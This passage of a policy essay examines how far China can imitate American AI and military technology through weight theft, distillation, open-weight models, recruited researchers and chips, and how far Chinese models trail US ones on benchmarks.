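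The Chinese military has also begun to seek systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its model weights. Gilli and Gilli's barriers hardly exist for this step. The military can hire a domestic company to adapt an available model, without having to steal a design, take apart a foreign product or persuade another government to sell it one.

But a request to buy a system shows only that somebody wants it. The system may never arrive, and if it does, soldiers may not trust it or find it useful. How hard a system is to field also depends on its task. An AI model that summarises documents at a headquarters does much the same work as it would in an office. One that recommends targets needs current information from many sensors and must keep working while an enemy jams the network and feeds it false data.

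General André Lanata of the French Air Force, then one of NATO's two supreme commanders, drew a similar distinction in his foreword to *NATO-Mation* (2020), by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues. He expected the commercial sector to keep supplying the technology. "The real battle is therefore one of the uses," he wrote. He thought armed forces would have to change their organisation, culture and procedures to benefit from the technology.

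Chinese defence analysts worry about a shortage of good military data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing, and whether commanders can trust an AI system's output. Gilli and Gilli would predict roughly these problems, since solving them takes experience as well as money. But the analysts' concerns are weak evidence that China is behind, because other armed forces face the same problems. The Chinese military has not yet used these systems against a capable enemy, so outsiders cannot tell how well it would use them.

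### Are drones and AI levelling the field?

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons, argued in June 2026 that drones and AI are reducing the advantage of stronger militaries. Gilli and Gilli had been more sceptical of drones, and in their article they expected advanced unmanned aircraft to become almost as complex and expensive as manned ones. In War on the Rocks, they argued that their point about the harm caused by tiny flaws also applies to Chinese unmanned aircraft.

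The two views are partly about different kinds of drone. A small attack drone built from commercial parts is cheap, and its maker can accept losing many. A stealth drone that has to survive modern air defences needs much of the precision of a stealth fighter. Gilli and Gilli may be right about stealth drones, and Scharre may be right about the effect of small attack drones. As with anti-ship missiles, large numbers of cheap weapons may be enough.

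AI could strengthen Scharre's case by removing some of the bottlenecks Andrea Gilli identified. He argued that drones would leave armed forces short of image analysts and bandwidth. But the Pentagon's Project Maven, which Horowitz describes, aimed to automate the analysis of drone video. A drone that can recognise objects itself also needs to send less video to its operators. Armed forces would still need people to test the software and check its mistakes, but they might need far fewer analysts than Gilli expected.

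How much cheap drones help depends on distance. Taiwan is about 100 miles from the Chinese coast, within reach of fairly cheap one-way attack drones. American forces would have to bring theirs across the Pacific or build more expensive ones that can fly much further. In a war over Taiwan, cheap drones could therefore help China offset American advantages in aircraft and submarines. They could also help Taiwan defend its beaches against an invasion fleet.

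## Copying AI models, chips and know-how: where the argument holds and where it fails

Chinese companies develop their own AI models and chips, but they can also take from American ones in several ways. Gilli and Gilli's two conditions for successful copying, low entry barriers and know-how that spreads, hold for some of these routes and not for others:

| Route | What the copier gets | What it still needs | Does the argument hold? |
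|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A working model | Chips to run it | Not for using the model, but mostly for making the next one |
| Distillation | Training data that passes on some abilities | Its own model, engineers and compute | Partly |
| Published research and open-weight models | Methods and complete models | Engineers and compute | Mostly not |
| Recruited researchers | Ideas and experience | A team and compute to apply them | Partly |
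| Chip designs | Drawings | Factories and decades of experience | Yes |
| Smuggled or rented chips | Finished chips | A steady supply | Not while the supply lasts |

### Stolen weights

A thief who steals model weights has the finished product, while one who steals a fighter's blueprint still has to build the aircraft. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, explained this to American senators in April 2026. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) estimated that a leading model's weights fill a file of several terabytes. Whoever steals that file gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

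Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, while the Soviet navy needed milling machines to use the propeller methods it had stolen. Stealing a fighter jet also provides only one aircraft, but a thief with a model's weights can run as many copies as the chips allow.

The argument is stronger for the next model, because the stolen weights don't include the training data, the training code or a record of failed experiments. Toner notes that a thief can modify the stolen model and build on it. But once the American company releases a better one, the thief has to steal again or work out how to build one as good.

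Even that limit may weaken, because an AI model that writes code and runs experiments can help design its successor, unlike a fighter jet. A country that stole such a model would gain some of the leader's research capacity along with the product.

The thefts Toner lists were of other things. In 2023 a hacker stole information about how OpenAI develops its technology from the company's internal messages. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. Hackers also took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

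China may now have more reason to steal the models themselves. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. Leading models have since become useful for hacking, and Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release. Lohn said that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, it would have to steal the model.

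### The dispute over distillation

Taking apart a jet engine does not reveal how its makers cast the turbine blades. Questioning an AI model is more useful to an imitator, who can train another model on the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for instance, distils its large Gemini models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing this with American models on a large scale and against the providers' terms.

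In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. In an April 23 memo, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, mainly by organisations based in China.

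At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation itself as a standard technique, according to a US official cited in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a detailed case that distillation matters. It describes AI training as a cycle. A developer first trains a model on huge amounts of text, then refines it with good worked solutions and rewards for solving hard problems. A better model can solve more of those problems, so it learns from more advanced examples, and its output can help train its successor. A developer that uses a stronger American model to supply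 examples or grade answers can make larger gains in each round.

CNAS adds that distillation saves Chinese companies some of their scarce compute, because American data centres do part of the computing. Other Chinese developers can then distil the improved model, so one company's gains can spread to others.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. CNAS says that even a third of this would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the set of worked examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. By these figures, a third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as many. That is still a lot of data, but its volume doesn't show how much it improved the Chinese models.

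CNAS acknowledges that nobody can measure the effect of distillation directly. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behaviour, arguing that they would be making a serious mistake if distillation weren't helping them. Their behaviour is good evidence that distillation is useful, but not that Chinese companies would be far behind without it.

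Toner was more cautious, telling the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model. She thought it unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and warned against assuming that their advances rest solely on theft, since their scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also played a part. But a US official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed.

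Events in November 2026 provide a rough test. Z.AI, a Beijing company, missed its planned release of a model called GLM-5.5 that month, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If so, losing access to distillation can help delay a major model. But Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on November 23 and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If true, the company can also make progress through its own engineering.

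American companies have an incentive to attribute Chinese progress to copying. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic, the source of the most widely quoted figures, has cited distillation in [urging tighter export controls](). Those controls would also hold back its competitors. Chinese companies, in turn, have an incentive to present their progress as their own.

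Toner and CNAS don't base their arguments on Gilli and Gilli, but distillation fits half of the brothers' theory. It helps only a developer that already has absorptive capacity, meaning a capable model, skilled engineers and chips. Chinese AI companies already had much of this, as German steelmakers did in 1906. But know-how spreads through distillation far more easily than the theory suggests. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University needed only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to assemble 10,750 examples for further training an Alibaba model. They also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could end up waiting for others to make breakthroughs.

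### Published models and recruited researchers

Much of the relevant knowledge is already public. Google researchers published an early form of distillation in 2015. With an open-weight model, even the finished model is free to download. In November 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters (the learned numbers in a model), according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026).

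With open-weight models, the United States can borrow from China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Lohn says that even major American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to another company. But the leading American laboratories do not publish their newest methods, so an imitator that relies on public work will start with somewhat older ones.

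Researchers can carry some of those methods to a new employer. Gilli and Gilli's doubts about how much one defecting engineer can supply apply less to AI, where, as Toner notes, a trade secret may be only one or a few sentences long. Learning such a secret might save a rival months of failed experiments, which would especially help a company short of chips. In this respect, an AI researcher may be more like Nikola Tesla than a member of the F-35 team. But the new employer still needs engineers and compute to use the idea, and one idea is only part of a training process.

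Lohn says China has tempted and coerced AI researchers into moving there, and that American policies have helped China by driving foreign talent away. This suggests that keeping researchers in the United States helps protect know-how as well as produce it.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Gilli and Gilli's argument is strongest for chips. Toner told the senators that stolen designs are of limited use without access to leading-edge factories, most of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC. Ding's files might help someone design an AI chip, but they would not provide the means to make it.

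The factories depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print tiny patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government has not let it sell any to China. Lohn points out that building one would be difficult even with stolen designs, and that keeping it running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. Gilli and Gilli make a similar point about organisational knowledge, although Lohn doesn't cite them.

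China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering the Dutch company's machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

Those dates could support either side. China had recruited experienced people and studied the finished product, yet still expected to need years to turn a prototype into something useful. But ASML took about eighteen years to go from its first prototype to chips on the market. If China did the same in much less time, copying would have helped it a great deal, contrary to what Gilli and Gilli predict. A few working chips in 2030 would not show this, because a factory needs machines that run reliably and cheaply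 all day.

China currently has far less computing power than the United States. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Part of the shortage is China's own choice. The United States loosened its export controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the US Commerce Secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn argues that Beijing accepts near-term shortages to build up its own industry. This strategy is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument, since companies gain experience by making things.

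Chinese companies can also get around the barrier, much as the Soviet navy did by buying milling machines. Lohn says they have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips. They also rent chips abroad. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

On November 19, 2026, the United States began restricting this kind of access by requiring licences. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Smuggling and renting chips are also less useful to an imitator than stealing a model, because a thief can copy a file for almost nothing, while smugglers have to deliver every chip.

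Export controls stop China from buying the best chips and the machines that make them, and the technology's complexity stops it from quickly making its own. Gilli and Gilli's theory explains only the effect of complexity. Without the controls, China could buy what it can't make, and if the technology were simpler, the controls would soon stop mattering because China could make its own.

### Know-how that companies are now writing down

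Lohn's testimony also directly challenges the part of the theory about tacit knowledge. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, work better when they have plenty of information, so companies are recording their procedures and institutional knowledge in a form that agents can read. Hackers can then steal written versions of experience that used to exist only in engineers' minds. Lohn thinks this increases the share of a company's "secret sauce" that can be stolen.

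If Lohn is right, a future hacker might get the blueprint and years of notes on why earlier versions failed. AI could also help the hacker understand the stolen files. No team of engineers could closely read everything that Chinese hackers reached on Pentagon servers, but an AI model could search it for the few pages that explain a particular fault.

Companies can't write everything down. An agent's records will include what engineers type, say and measure, but probably not how a machine sounds shortly before it fails, unless someone has installed a microphone. The records will also leave out anything nobody has noticed, which may have happened with the impurity in Fogbank. Even with complete records, a thief would still need the right factory to use them.

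Lohn gives no example of a country that has built an advanced product from stolen records of this kind. The argument is a forecast, and it seems most plausible for software companies, where people and AI agents already do most of their work in text. Know-how may therefore be easier to steal from an AI laboratory than from a jet engine maker.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, measures how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on an index that combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had the highest score, 368. Measured to November 4, when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the gap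 was 64 days.

Other measurements suggest a longer gap, though most are older. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 to be about eight months behind.

The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so those results are probably a better guide to general ability. Raschka's figure may therefore make Kimi look stronger than it is, and it also leaves out any stronger models that American laboratories have not released.

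Percentage gaps are even less informative, because when two models score near the maximum on a test, a small difference in scores can reflect a large difference in ability. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models in Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

The gap also varies by skill. In July, American and British government testers ran Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on a hacking benchmark. The model scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. But this was only one benchmark, with 41 tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute used a much wider range of hacking tests and found that two other Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most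 of 2025, according to Import AI (2026).

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weak hacking score. If so, an imitator would be good only at the skills it managed to extract. But CNAS, discussing a similar pattern in other tests, points out that Chinese companies may be putting their limited resources into the most profitable skills.

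By any of these measures the gap is months, compared with the twelve years between the F-22 and the J-20. This is evidence against the idea that imitators of complex technology fall far behind. But AI models become obsolete much faster than fighters, and three months is half of Moonshot's usual interval between major releases.

### Is the target moving faster?

An imitator has to catch up with a leader that keeps advancing, which becomes harder if AI speeds up research at the leading laboratories. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic had METR's most informative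 evidence largely redacted.

If AI progress doubles in speed, a three-month lag covers as much progress as a six-month lag did before. Avi Parrack, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the American lead in chips will also matter more as AI does more of the research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. China's weakness in chips, where Gilli and Gilli's argument is strongest, would then also slow its progress on models.

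JS Denain of Epoch AI did not think the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published were strong evidence that AI progress would soon start to sustain itself. Denain was speaking with Lambert (2026) in September, before METR's assessment, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

Faster American research may also speed up Chinese progress, because a better American model is a better teacher for distillation and a more useful research assistant for anyone who can access it. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore separate the abilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggling and espionage. The larger the derived share, the more Chinese progress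 will depend on American progress and on how well American companies guard their models.

The public record doesn't yet show China falling further behind. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in the summer, and that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. But the November restrictions on overseas chips came after both releases. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay comes from faster US research and how much from tighter controls on chips and distillation.
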